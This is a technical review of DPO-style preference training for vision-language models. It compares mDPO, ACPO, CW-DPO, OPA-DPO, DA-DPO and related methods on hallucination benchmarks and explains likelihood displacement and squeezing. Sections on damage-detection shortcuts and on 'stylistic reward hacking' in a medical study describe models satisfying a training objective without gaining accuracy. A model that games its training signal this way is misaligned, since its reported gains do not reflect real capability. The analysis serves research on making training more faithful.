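*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines the same kind of image preference as mDPO with text preferences at the level of whole answers, segments and single tokens. Liu and colleagues describe its rejected images as originals with noise gradually added by the forward process of a diffusion model. Fu and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.6's internal representations for 150 examples and found that DPO did little to bring images closer to their correct descriptions or to separate correct descriptions from hallucinated ones. CHiP did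 better on both. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.9%, compared with 14.1% for the original model and 11% for DPO. On AMBER, the rate was 24.5% for CHiP, 48.6% for the original model and 38.9% for DPO. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the image preference and how much from the finer text preferences.

Image-based methods have not always beaten DPO when other researchers tested them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, retrained three models on RLHF-V data and averaged the relative improvement over five benchmarks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO gained 21.1%, CHiP 5.6% and mDPO 0.2%. DPO also beat both on two Qwen2.5-VL models. The comparison may be unfair to mDPO, because the team kept mDPO's original $\beta$ of 0.1, which worked badly for the team's own method, and described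 mDPO's rejected image as the output of a diffusion model rather than a crop. Still, the advantage of an image loss appears to depend a good deal on settings and data.

### Could a model just detect the damage?

The mDPO image loss compares the same answer given an intact image and a cropped or noisy one, so a model cannot lower it by judging the wording alone. It could still lower the loss by learning to recognise crops or noise and giving ordinary descriptions less probability whenever it finds them, moving that probability to something else, such as a remark that the picture is unclear. The model need not have learned to tell a red car from a blue one, and since users mostly supply intact images, its everyday answers could stay the same. The ordinary DPO term in mDPO does not prevent this, because a model can satisfy that term using the wording alone.

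mDPO's results are evidence against the most extreme version of this. Hallucination fell on intact images when the team added the image loss, which a damage detector alone would not explain. The choice of rejected image also mattered. When Wang and colleagues used a random other photograph, which a model can reject from its general subject, Bunny's CHAIRs was 40.7%, no better than the 40.3% without any image loss. Small crops gave 27.0% and larger ones 33.7%. On MMHalBench, though, random photographs produced most of the gain, with a score of 2.81 against 2.36 without the image loss and 2.96 with small crops. Easy contrasts were enough for one benchmark and useless for the other.

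Liu and colleagues compared five kinds of contrast image for both SymMPO and mDPO. Black images and crops gave worse results than similar, synthetic or noisy images. The shortcut explanation fits the poor results with black images but not the better results with noisy ones, since heavy noise should be about as easy to detect. The researchers instead suggest that black images and crops did worse because they lose the content the question is about.

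The closest thing to a test is a comparison between edited and synthetic images. Deng and colleagues argue that a model can reject a synthetic image by its style or background, whereas an edited one forces it to find the changed detail. Edited images were much closer to the originals, with a mean CLIP similarity of 94.72 against 72.88 for synthetic ones, and during training the model ranked fewer of the edited pairs correctly. All the methods scored higher with edited data, including plain DPO, which gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the rewritten answers, because plain DPO does not compare images.

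None of this directly shows whether a model has learned to detect damage. A direct test would give the trained model a damaged image and compare the probabilities of a correct answer and a wrong one in the same style. If both fell by the same amount, the model would be reacting to the damage. Measuring the drop in accuracy on damaged images would not settle the question. *UMM-JEPA* (2026), a study of pretraining, blanked out half the patches of each image. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points for the new model and 2.3 for a Qwen-VL model. The researchers note that the larger drop could mean either stronger reliance on the image or less tolerance of missing pixels.

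Another option is to use the damage only to generate data. *VisualDeltas* (2026) varies an image's resolution so that the model produces a better and a worse answer, then applies DPO to the pair. Detecting the damage does not lower the DPO loss. However, the two answers may still differ in wording, which brings back the shortcut that mDPO was designed to remove.

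## Why can training make the correct answer less likely?

Even a model that uses the image may become less likely to give the correct answer. The DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected answer falls further. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by −20 and that of the rejected answer by −60. The implicit rewards are −2 and −6, so the margin is 4 and the loss is about 0.018. This low loss suggests that training worked, but the chosen answer is now $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely.

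How much this matters depends on the answer's length. If the answer has ten tokens, each has become about 7 times less likely on average, which would certainly change what the model writes. If it has 100 tokens, the same total drop makes each only about 1.2 times less likely on average, and no particular 100-token caption was likely to appear word for word even before training.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement: the loss falls, but so does the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For an image of a dog on a carpet, it is benign if "a dog on the carpet" loses probability to "a dog on the rug", but catastrophic if it loses probability to "a cat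 on the carpet", because the model is then learning to hallucinate.

Catastrophic displacement can occur in very simple settings. Razin and colleagues trained small text models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the words that became more likely included "Yes".

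### How lowering one answer lowers the other

The same parameters produce both answers, so a change meant for one affects the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the effect of one small training step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and $C$ for a positive number that includes the step size. Then

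$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The gap between the two log-probabilities grows by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the log-probability of the chosen answer changes by $-C$ and that of the rejected answer by $-4C$. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, so it is more common for both answers to become less likely than for both to become more likely.

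Razin and colleagues explain why training can shift probability to a word with the opposite meaning. A language model has an output vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. When the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ are both single tokens, the log-probability of any other token changes in line with $W_z \cdot (W_{y_w} - W_{y_l})$. If the two answers are "No" and "Never", their vectors are similar, so subtracting one from the other removes much of their shared meaning. The remaining vector can point towards an unrelated word or even "Yes".

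Another mechanism is the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses to explain why chosen answers become less likely late in DPO training. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and training takes one step to make the third less likely. The gradient lowers that word's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second word becomes less likely although the step did not target it, and the first word's probability rises by more than the third's falls. If the second word is correct and the first is "fork", the word that usually follows, squeezing would produce a hallucination. DPO also raises the probability of the chosen answer, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

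Part of the fall may have a purely mathematical cause. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be above zero. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of such answers or leaves it the same. But chosen answers usually aren't a random sample from the reference model, because someone picked them as the better answers or a different model wrote them, so their likelihood can rise.

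### Do the shared words suffer?

In vision-language data, the chosen and rejected answers often describe the same objects correctly and differ in one detail. Huang and colleagues, who proposed the ACPO method, argue that penalising the rejected answer therefore also lowers the probability of the correct words the two answers share.

This can't be literally true of words before the first difference, because they contribute nothing to the gradient. In the earlier pair, "A dog lies on the carpet" and "A dog lies on the sofa", the first five words cancel in the margin whatever the model's parameters are. Their probabilities can still shift, but only because the updates for "carpet" and "sofa" change parameters that every word depends on.

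After the first word where the two answers differ, their terms no longer cancel. Suppose both answers continue with "beside a chair". DPO raises the probability of "chair" after the carpet text and lowers it after the sofa text. Because the two contexts are so similar, the model will tend to move both probabilities in the direction of the stronger push. The push on a word's score is one minus the word's probability. If "chair" has a probability of 0.9 after "carpet" and 0.7 after "sofa", the upward push is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.3, so "chair" becomes less likely in both answers even though it is correct.

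Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this for two answers that differ in one word. To a first approximation, training leaves the probabilities of the words before the difference unchanged, makes the differing word in the chosen answer more likely, and makes every shared word after it less likely. A longer shared ending therefore lowers the chosen answer's probability more. The proof assumes that the shared words are at least as likely in the chosen answer as in the rejected one. If the 0.9 and 0.7 were swapped, "chair" would become more likely instead.

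The researchers tested the idea by training GPT-2 small, an early text model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen answer rose only when the answers were single words. It fell further when the answer was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" than when it was "Positive sentiment". These results fit the theory, except that by the inequality above, the probability should have risen in the runs where it fell. The researchers suspect that the first-order approximation is too crude.

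Shared words can't be the whole explanation in any case, because "No" and "Never" share none. Razin and colleagues also sorted a text preference dataset by how many edits separated the two answers and trained on different slices of it. Similar wording did not predict displacement. A better predictor was the similarity of the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the two answers, their score is

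$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients. Slices with higher scores produced larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen answers, while on the lowest-scoring slices those answers became more likely. These experiments all used text models, so it is still unclear how much shared words matter in image descriptions.

### How ACPO changes the balance

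ACPO, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, reduces the weight of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. It first sets a target margin that grows with length:

$$\tau = \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues use $\delta = 0.1$, so if both answers in the opening example have ten tokens, the target is 2. They interpret this as making the model about 1.105 times more confident per token. But their reward already includes $\beta = 0.1$, so a reward of 0.1 per token corresponds to a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

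The next step is to find the coefficient $\alpha$ that would make the margin equal the target if it multiplied the rejected reward. Solving $r_w - \alpha r_l = \tau$ with the rewards of −2 and −6 gives

$$\alpha = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l} = \frac{-2 - 2}{-6} \approx 0.67$$

In theory the method limits $\alpha$ to between 0 and 1. In the experiments, the team computed it for each batch and kept it between 0.3 and 0.95. The loss and its gradient are then

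$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\sigma(-u)\big(\nabla_\theta r_w - \alpha \nabla_\theta r_l\big), \qquad u = r_w - \alpha r_l$$

Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant, so the model cannot lower the loss by manipulating the coefficient.

In the example, $\alpha$ was chosen so that $u$ equals 2. The chosen answer gets a weight of $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.119$, and the rejected answer gets two thirds of that, 0.079. Standard DPO, with its margin of 4, would give both a weight of 0.018. So ACPO penalises this rejected answer over four times as hard as DPO would, even though the pair has passed its target. The coefficient, which Huang and colleagues describe as relaxing the penalty, relaxes it only relative to the push on the chosen answer.

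When the rejected reward is negative, the case the team analyses, $\alpha$ rises to its upper limit if the margin is below the target, and ACPO is nearly the same as DPO. If the rewards were +1 and +0.5, the formula would give −2, and the lower limit would set $\alpha$ to 0.3. The penalty would then be weak while the margin still needed to grow.

The team trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had no earlier preference training. They compared ACPO with DPO and several variants on the same data. The table gives scores on POPE, the yes/no test for objects.

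| Training | InternVL3-14B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO (squared loss, limits overfitting) | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO (averages over length, no reference model) | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| β-DPO (adjusts $\beta$ for each batch) | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| DPO-Shift (fixed offset in the loss) | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models worse at this test, and ACPO made both slightly better. On a different test, MM-IFEval, which measures how well models follow instructions about images, the 14B model scored 0.480 before training, 0.500 after DPO and 0.570 after ACPO. The smaller model did best with ACPO on 8 of 11 benchmarks.

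Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly, because the roughly 320,000 preference pairs are private. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model itself wrote the rejected ones, sometimes by continuing a truncated chosen answer without the image. Other pairs teach the model to answer structured questions correctly or follow a required format, which may explain part of the gain on MM-IFEval. Every method used the same pairs, so comparing the methods is still informative, but the results could differ on public data.

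### Anchoring the chosen answer or cooling the rejected one

A more direct remedy is to add a loss term that depends only on the chosen answer and raises its probability. In a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers towards zero, but DPO with such a term did not.

The reward anchor in mDPO is a term of this kind. With the default threshold of zero, it is

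$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma(r_w)$$

When the chosen reward is −2, the anchor pushes it up with a weight of $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, compared with 0.018 from DPO. The anchor only encourages a positive reward, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing one. Its weight falls to 0.5 when the reward reaches zero and keeps falling as the reward rises. They also tried anchors that pushed the rewards for rejected answers and damaged images below zero. Neither addition helped much, and with both, the share of Bunny's descriptions with a wrong object rose from 27.0% to 34.7%.

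Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, presented at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, target the squeezing effect instead. They argue that rejected answers which the model already finds very unlikely teach it little but still disturb training. Their method, CW-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's log ratio by a "cooling weight". With the default settings given in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, this is

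$$w_c = \sigma(\bar\ell + 3)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token. Suppose the rejected answer in the example started with an average of −1. Its weight was then 0.88. After a fall of 60 over ten tokens, the average is −7 and the weight is 0.018, so training almost ignores the answer.

The next table compares how strongly each method would push on each answer's log-probability at this point in the example, in multiples of $\beta$ times the gradient of that log-probability.

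| Method | Raising the chosen answer | Lowering the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| DPO with mDPO's anchor | 0.899 | 0.018 |
| ACPO | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| CW-DPO | 0.869 | 0.016 |

The anchor and CW-DPO would push strongly to raise the lost likelihood again, while ACPO would push more gently and keep penalising the rejected answer. This compares only the weights, and how the answers' likelihoods change also depends on how strongly the answers' gradients overlap.

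CW-DPO also has a first stage, before preference training, in which the model imitates good captions and receives a penalty based on bad ones. Zhang and colleagues say this stage keeps bad captions from becoming too unlikely, but their formula, as written, does the opposite. The penalty is $\lambda \max(0, C - \text{NLL})$, where NLL is the average negative log-probability of the bad captions, so it applies when those captions are too likely and disappears once they are unlikely enough. The stage may still work well, but for a different reason than the one they give.

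The first stage seems to matter more than the cooling. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ordinary imitation scored 136.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. The first stage alone reached 140.7 and the full method 142.6. Replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowered the full method's score only to 141.5. Zhang and colleagues did find signs of less squeezing. DPO often put over 80% of the probability on the top token, while CW-DPO kept it at 50–60%. But they report no hallucination benchmark, so it is unclear from their results whether less squeezing means fewer invented objects.

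### Does displacement cause the hallucination?

Huang and colleagues call displacement a primary cause of hallucination in vision-language models, but their own DPO run fits this claim poorly. The chosen reward rose early in training, then declined and ended near +2, while the rejected reward ended at −25. A reward of +2 means that the chosen answers were still far more likely than under the reference model. Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the start of training with the end, so by their definition none occurred. DPO still lowered the POPE scores of both models.

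The scores only loosely fit the hypothesis that the chosen reward's decline from its peak did the damage. If it did, methods that better preserve this reward should score higher. IPO barely moved the chosen reward, but it beat DPO on the larger model and lost to it on the smaller one. DPO-Shift kept about half of ACPO's gain in chosen reward, yet on the larger model it came within 0.22 points of ACPO on POPE. Fixing ACPO's $\alpha$ at 1 lowered its POPE score from 89.22 to 86.89, but that setting is DPO, so the test repeats the main comparison. The test shows that the coefficient helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the chosen reward, because the coefficient also changes how strongly training pushes on both answers.

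The mDPO experiments come closer to isolating the effect, because Wang and colleagues added the anchor and the image loss separately. The anchor lowered the share of Bunny's descriptions that contained a wrong object by 4 percentage points on its own and by about 7 when added to the image loss. This would be expected if displacement caused hallucination. However, the anchor also trains the model to imitate good answers, which could reduce errors even if displacement were harmless.

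The best causal evidence comes from text models. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so making the rejected refusal less likely also made the chosen one less likely. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the drop disappeared. Adding a loss term that made the chosen answers more likely also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less than filtering did. Filtering changes more than displacement, since it also leaves far fewer pairs and favours those that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, but the researchers had predicted which pairs would do harm, and removing them prevented it. None of these vision-language studies reports a similar test for hallucinated objects.

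There is also evidence that making better answers more likely does not always improve a model. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the likelihood of better answers with how often a judge preferred the model's output to GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Raising the likelihood did not consistently raise this win rate, and the best models were not those with the largest gap in likelihood between better and worse answers.

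A decisive experiment would train several copies of a vision-language model on the same pairs to the same margin, but hold the chosen answers at a different likelihood in each copy. It would measure, on new images, whether the lost probability went to descriptions of absent objects or to harmless paraphrases. Displacement is a plausible contributor to hallucination, but the vision-language results show only that some methods designed to prevent it also reduce errors. Developers can easily track the chosen reward during training, and a steep fall is a reason to check the outputs, although the DPO runs on InternVL3 show that a positive value does not guarantee good outputs.

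## When does a model learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their accuracy?

Even when training makes the chosen answers more likely, the model may only be learning their style. The risk is greatest when the two answers in a pair come from different sources. In many datasets, people or stronger models write the chosen answers, while the model being trained writes the rejected ones. The two sets of answers then differ in length, layout and phrasing as well as accuracy, and these style differences recur across pairs. A factual error usually concerns one object in one image, so style can predict which answer was chosen more reliably than any particular fact can.

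### Short reference answers in a medical study

Reference answers in medical datasets tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who introduce FIRE-MPO in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, ran DPO with the reference text as the chosen answer and the model's own output as the rejected one. This raised reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the chosen answer higher. The model's answers also shifted to the length of the references, but their medical accuracy did not improve. The researchers call this stylistic reward hacking, which is reward hacking in the wider sense.

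A model can learn style instead of accuracy partly because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the reference answer is "Left lung" and the model wrote an 80-token paragraph that places the problem in the right lung. If training makes each token in the paragraph about 1.65 times less likely, the paragraph's log-probability falls by 40. With $\beta = 0.1$, that drop alone gives a margin of 4. The model has learned to avoid paragraphs but may still confuse left and right.

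The team then built pairs from the model's own answers. When an answer was wrong, an outside model replaced only the wrong phrase with the correct fact, and the edited version became the chosen answer. When an answer was right, it became the chosen one, and the outside model inserted a plausible error to make the rejected one. For chest X-ray reports, the team told the outside model to change at most two or three words per sentence. After training on these pairs, the model's answers stayed closer to its original style.

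A further comparison separates the effect of whose style the answers follow from the effect of whether both answers in a pair share a style, since the two had changed together. The table gives accuracy for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical vision-language model, on two sets of questions about medical scans. Closed questions have a fixed set of answers and open questions do not.

| Preference pairs | SLAKE, closed (%) | SLAKE, open (%) | VQA-RAD, closed (%) | VQA-RAD, open (%) |
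|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 70.3 | 47.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Reference text chosen, model's answer rejected | 73.6 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 38.9 |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Both answers in the model's style | 79.4 | 55.4 | 71.7 | 39.5 |

Training on pairs whose two answers differed in style barely helped with open questions and helped slightly with closed ones. Most of the gain on SLAKE came from matching the styles. Overall accuracy on SLAKE rose from 56.6% with mismatched pairs to 62.1% when both answers followed the reference style, and to 63.6% when both followed the model's. On VQA-RAD, the reference style did better than the model's, at 61.2% against 58.1%. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues attribute this to VQA-RAD's short answers, which can't differ much in style. So a consistent style difference within each pair seems to hurt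 accuracy more than unfamiliar wording does.

### Why DPO learns little from answers the model would not write

Unfamiliar wording may still cause trouble of its own. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the researchers argue that DPO cannot learn a chosen answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability. They count an answer as on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above a small threshold, whoever wrote it. Their argument starts from the KL penalty:

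$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ approaches zero for some answer while $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ does not, the penalty grows without limit. The best model under the DPO objective must therefore also give that answer a probability near zero.

The gradient can also nearly vanish before the model learns to write the preferred answer. Suppose training raises a corrected description's log-probability from −200 to −160. With $\beta = 0.1$, its implicit reward is now 4. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the pair's weight $\sigma(-M)$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, and learning from the pair has nearly stopped. Yet the model is still very unlikely to write anything like the description.

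A language model gives every answer some probability, so the penalty is always finite and Yang and colleagues' "never" is too strong. The penalty can still be large. The exact solution multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-probability is 200 below a rival's needs a reward advantage of 20 to become equally likely. An advantage of 4 already corresponds to a 98% preference. Long answers all have a low probability of being produced word for word, so the average log-probability per token is a better guide than a probability threshold.

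The team measured that average on 200 answers that GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, had substantially revised. Ordinary DPO hardly changed the average. The KL divergence per token between the trained model and the original LLaVA-1.5-7B was only 0.039.

Yang and colleagues also find a weakness in each common way of building preference pairs. Some developers create the rejected answer by inserting errors into a standard answer, so training penalises mistakes that the model may never make. Others have an expert correct the model's answer and use the correction as the chosen answer, which is then off-policy. RLAIF-V samples both answers from the model and has another model rank them, but both may contain the same hallucination.

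### OPA-DPO's four steps

The remedy, on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), changes the model before preference training so that the corrected answers are no longer unlikely. It has four steps.

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V rates each sentence for hallucination and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Developers fine-tune the model to imitate both the corrected answers and the dataset's reference answers.
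4. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting point and reference model for DPO, which favours the corrected and reference answers over the original ones.

The last step gives more weight to the sentences GPT-4V marked as wrong, and includes an image loss and an anchor like those in mDPO. The damaged image has 30% of its pixels masked. The team used 4,800 examples. The hallucination rates in the table show the effect of the fine-tuning separately from that of the preference training.

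| Training | 7B, AMBER Hal (%) | 7B, Object HalBench CHAIRs (%) | 13B, AMBER Hal (%) | 13B, Object HalBench CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| Preference training only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

The combination roughly halves the hallucination that remains after preference training alone. But preference training alone also worked quite well, even though its chosen answers were off-policy, so the model must have learned something from those answers or from the added losses.

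The theory predicts that the fine-tuning makes preference training more effective. On AMBER, preference training lowered the smaller model's Hal by 12.1 points without the fine-tuning and by 11.6 points after it, so the benefits of the two steps seem to simply add up. For the larger model, the reductions were 4.3 and 8.6 points, which fits the theory better. Fine-tuning on corrected answers teaches accuracy directly as well as making those answers more likely, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Some of the final reduction also came with omissions, as the smaller model's coverage of the objects in AMBER's images fell from 51.6% to 47.9%.

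### Replacing only the chosen answer

Two later studies come closer to a controlled comparison. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in two rounds. The first round used reference answers as the chosen ones, mainly to make the model's answers longer. The answers became much longer, but CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell only from 55.0% to 48.7%.

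For the second round, the updated model wrote five answers to each question. A classifier, which also received the correct answer, estimated how likely each was to contain a hallucination. The acceptable answer least likely to contain one became the chosen answer, and the worst became the rejected answer. Training on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss lowered CHAIRs to 13.7%. When reference texts replaced the chosen answers and everything else stayed the same, CHAIRs was 24.3%. The hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 34% with the model's own answers and 48% with the reference texts. The swap changed both how familiar the chosen answers were to the model and how much the two answers in each pair differed in style, so either could explain the difference.

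Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. They argue that an off-policy update on one word never narrows the gap between the most probable wrong word and a correct alternative that is not in the pair. In the earlier three-word example of the squeezing effect, this holds when training lowers the probability of a rejected word. The gap between the top word, at 0.70, and the next, at 0.25, widens from 0.45 to 0.63. But an equally large step that raises the probability of the third word narrows the gap to about 0.23. The argument is therefore stronger against rejected answers with artificial errors than against chosen answers from other authors.

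Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of correcting LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*. In one, GPT-4V corrected the answers. In the other, LLaVA rewrote its own answers after a checking system identified the errors, then added missing details. Before training, LLaVA gave GPT-4V's corrections a much lower average log-probability per token than its original answers, while its own corrections were about as likely as the originals. The team then trained on 5,200 pairs of each kind.

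| Corrected answers written by | Object HalBench CHAIRs (%) | AMBER Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4V | 38.4 | 31.7 |
| The model itself | 12.2 | 12.6 |

Style may not account for all of this large difference. The self-corrected answers had to pass repeated checks, and those that kept failing were discarded. The model wrote the corrections itself, but much of the knowledge in them came from the two object detectors and two Qwen3-VL models, each with at least 30 billion parameters, that did the checking. AVES-DPO, the method that trains on these self-corrections, also cut coverage on AMBER from 50.5% to 40.8%.

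### Overfitting to easy pairs

A pair of answers can be easy to tell apart because they differ in style or because one contains an obvious factual error. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *DA-DPO* that DPO puts too much emphasis on easy pairs and learns too little from those that require close attention to the image.

They estimated the difficulty of each pair in two ways, using CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA-1.5-7B to measure how much more probable the chosen answer is. A larger gap means an easier pair. They held out a tenth of a dataset of 180,000 pairs, divided the held-out pairs into four equal buckets by difficulty, and tracked the implicit rewards during training. The harder buckets always had lower rewards than the easier ones. This alone doesn't show overfitting, since any learner will do better on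 easier examples.

A second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on one bucket of training pairs at a time.

| Training pairs | CLIP buckets, AMBER Hal (%) | CLIP buckets, CHAIRs (%) | LLaVA buckets, AMBER Hal (%) | LLaVA buckets, CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 54.7 | 36.4 | 54.7 |
| Hardest quarter | 37.6 | 41.3 | 35.4 | 46.7 |
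| Second hardest | 37.5 | 43.0 | 32.3 | 42.3 |
| Second easiest | 37.9 | 51.0 | 30.5 | 48.3 |
| Easiest quarter | 38.9 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 46.3 |

With CLIP's difficulty estimates, CHAIRs on Object HalBench rises steadily from 41.3% to 52.7% as the pairs get easier. LLaVA's estimates show no such trend, and with them the hardest quarter of the pairs gave the worst of the four results on AMBER. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, for instance because the rejected answer is correct. The idea that easy pairs teach less has some support, but that support depends on how one measures difficulty.

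DA-DPO keeps all the pairs and multiplies each margin by a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2, with higher values for easier pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat\beta M), \qquad \text{weight} = \hat\beta\, \sigma(-\hat\beta M)$$

At the start of training, when the margin $M$ is 0, the easiest pairs have a weight close to 1.0 and the hardest have 0.5. Once the margin passes about 0.9, the hardest pairs get more weight. At a margin of 2, their weight is 0.119, compared with 0.036 for the easiest. The method lets the model learn easy pairs quickly and then keeps it from increasing their margin much further.

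On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER's Hal was 35.7% with DPO and 28.0% with DA-DPO. Coverage was almost the same (58.4% and 57.4%), so omission does not explain this gain. Accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, was 62.0% before training, 45.3% after DPO and 59.8% after DA-DPO. Deleting the easiest quarter of the pairs reduced CHAIRs about as much as DA-DPO's reweighting did, but it lowered scores on SeedBench, another general test. Reweighting scored higher than DPO on SeedBench.

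#### Changing words in the question

*TARS* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) also tries to stop the model from fitting fixed patterns in the data, but it does so by changing the question. During training, it uses CLIP to find the words in the question least related to the image, then masks or replaces them, leaving the image and both answers unchanged. An extra loss compares the model's internal representations by their frequencies along the text, which is meant to preserve the overall meaning while tolerating local changes.

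With 4,800 pairs, the version that masks words lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal score on AMBER to 13.2%, compared with 35.4% before training and 26.4% after DPO. Coverage was 59.6%, compared with 56.6% after DPO. The advantage over DPO was much smaller on Object HalBench, where CHAIRs was 12.0% compared with 14.0%.

Zhang and colleagues describe TARS as a contest in which one side looks for the most damaging change to the question and the other learns to withstand it. In practice, the method uses CLIP scores to choose which words to change, rather than searching for the change that raises the loss most. Changing words without CLIP selection or the frequency loss still lowered Hal from 26.4% to 18.5%, about 60% of the full improvement.

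The team also tracked the loss over 20 epochs, compared with three for the main results. DPO reached the lowest training loss but did worst on test questions with altered words. TARS had a higher training loss but the lowest test loss on both altered and unaltered questions. These results are better evidence of overfitting than the reward curves for easy and hard pairs.

It's less clear that TARS removes the shortcut through style. If every chosen answer is shorter than the rejected one, changing a word in the question doesn't alter that. The method may work mainly as general regularisation, much as noise often keeps a model from memorising its training data. Adding more varied chosen answers also helped a good deal. Ordinary DPO reached a Hal of 16.0% after the team used a language model to write enough of them to bring the data to 28,800 pairs. Those extra answers came from another model,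 so off-policy text is not always a handicap.

### Can a stronger model teach a weaker one to guess?

A stronger model may also notice things that the model in training cannot make out. Suppose the stronger model's caption mentions a tiny computer mouse beside a laptop. A weaker model trained to reproduce such captions may learn to expect small objects on desks and start inventing them. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a supervision-perception mismatch.

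They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10,000 examples from three sources and measured the results on AMBER.

| Fine-tuning data | CHAIR (%) | Hal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 31.2 |
| Captions from Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaVA's own captions | 7.5 | 30.6 |
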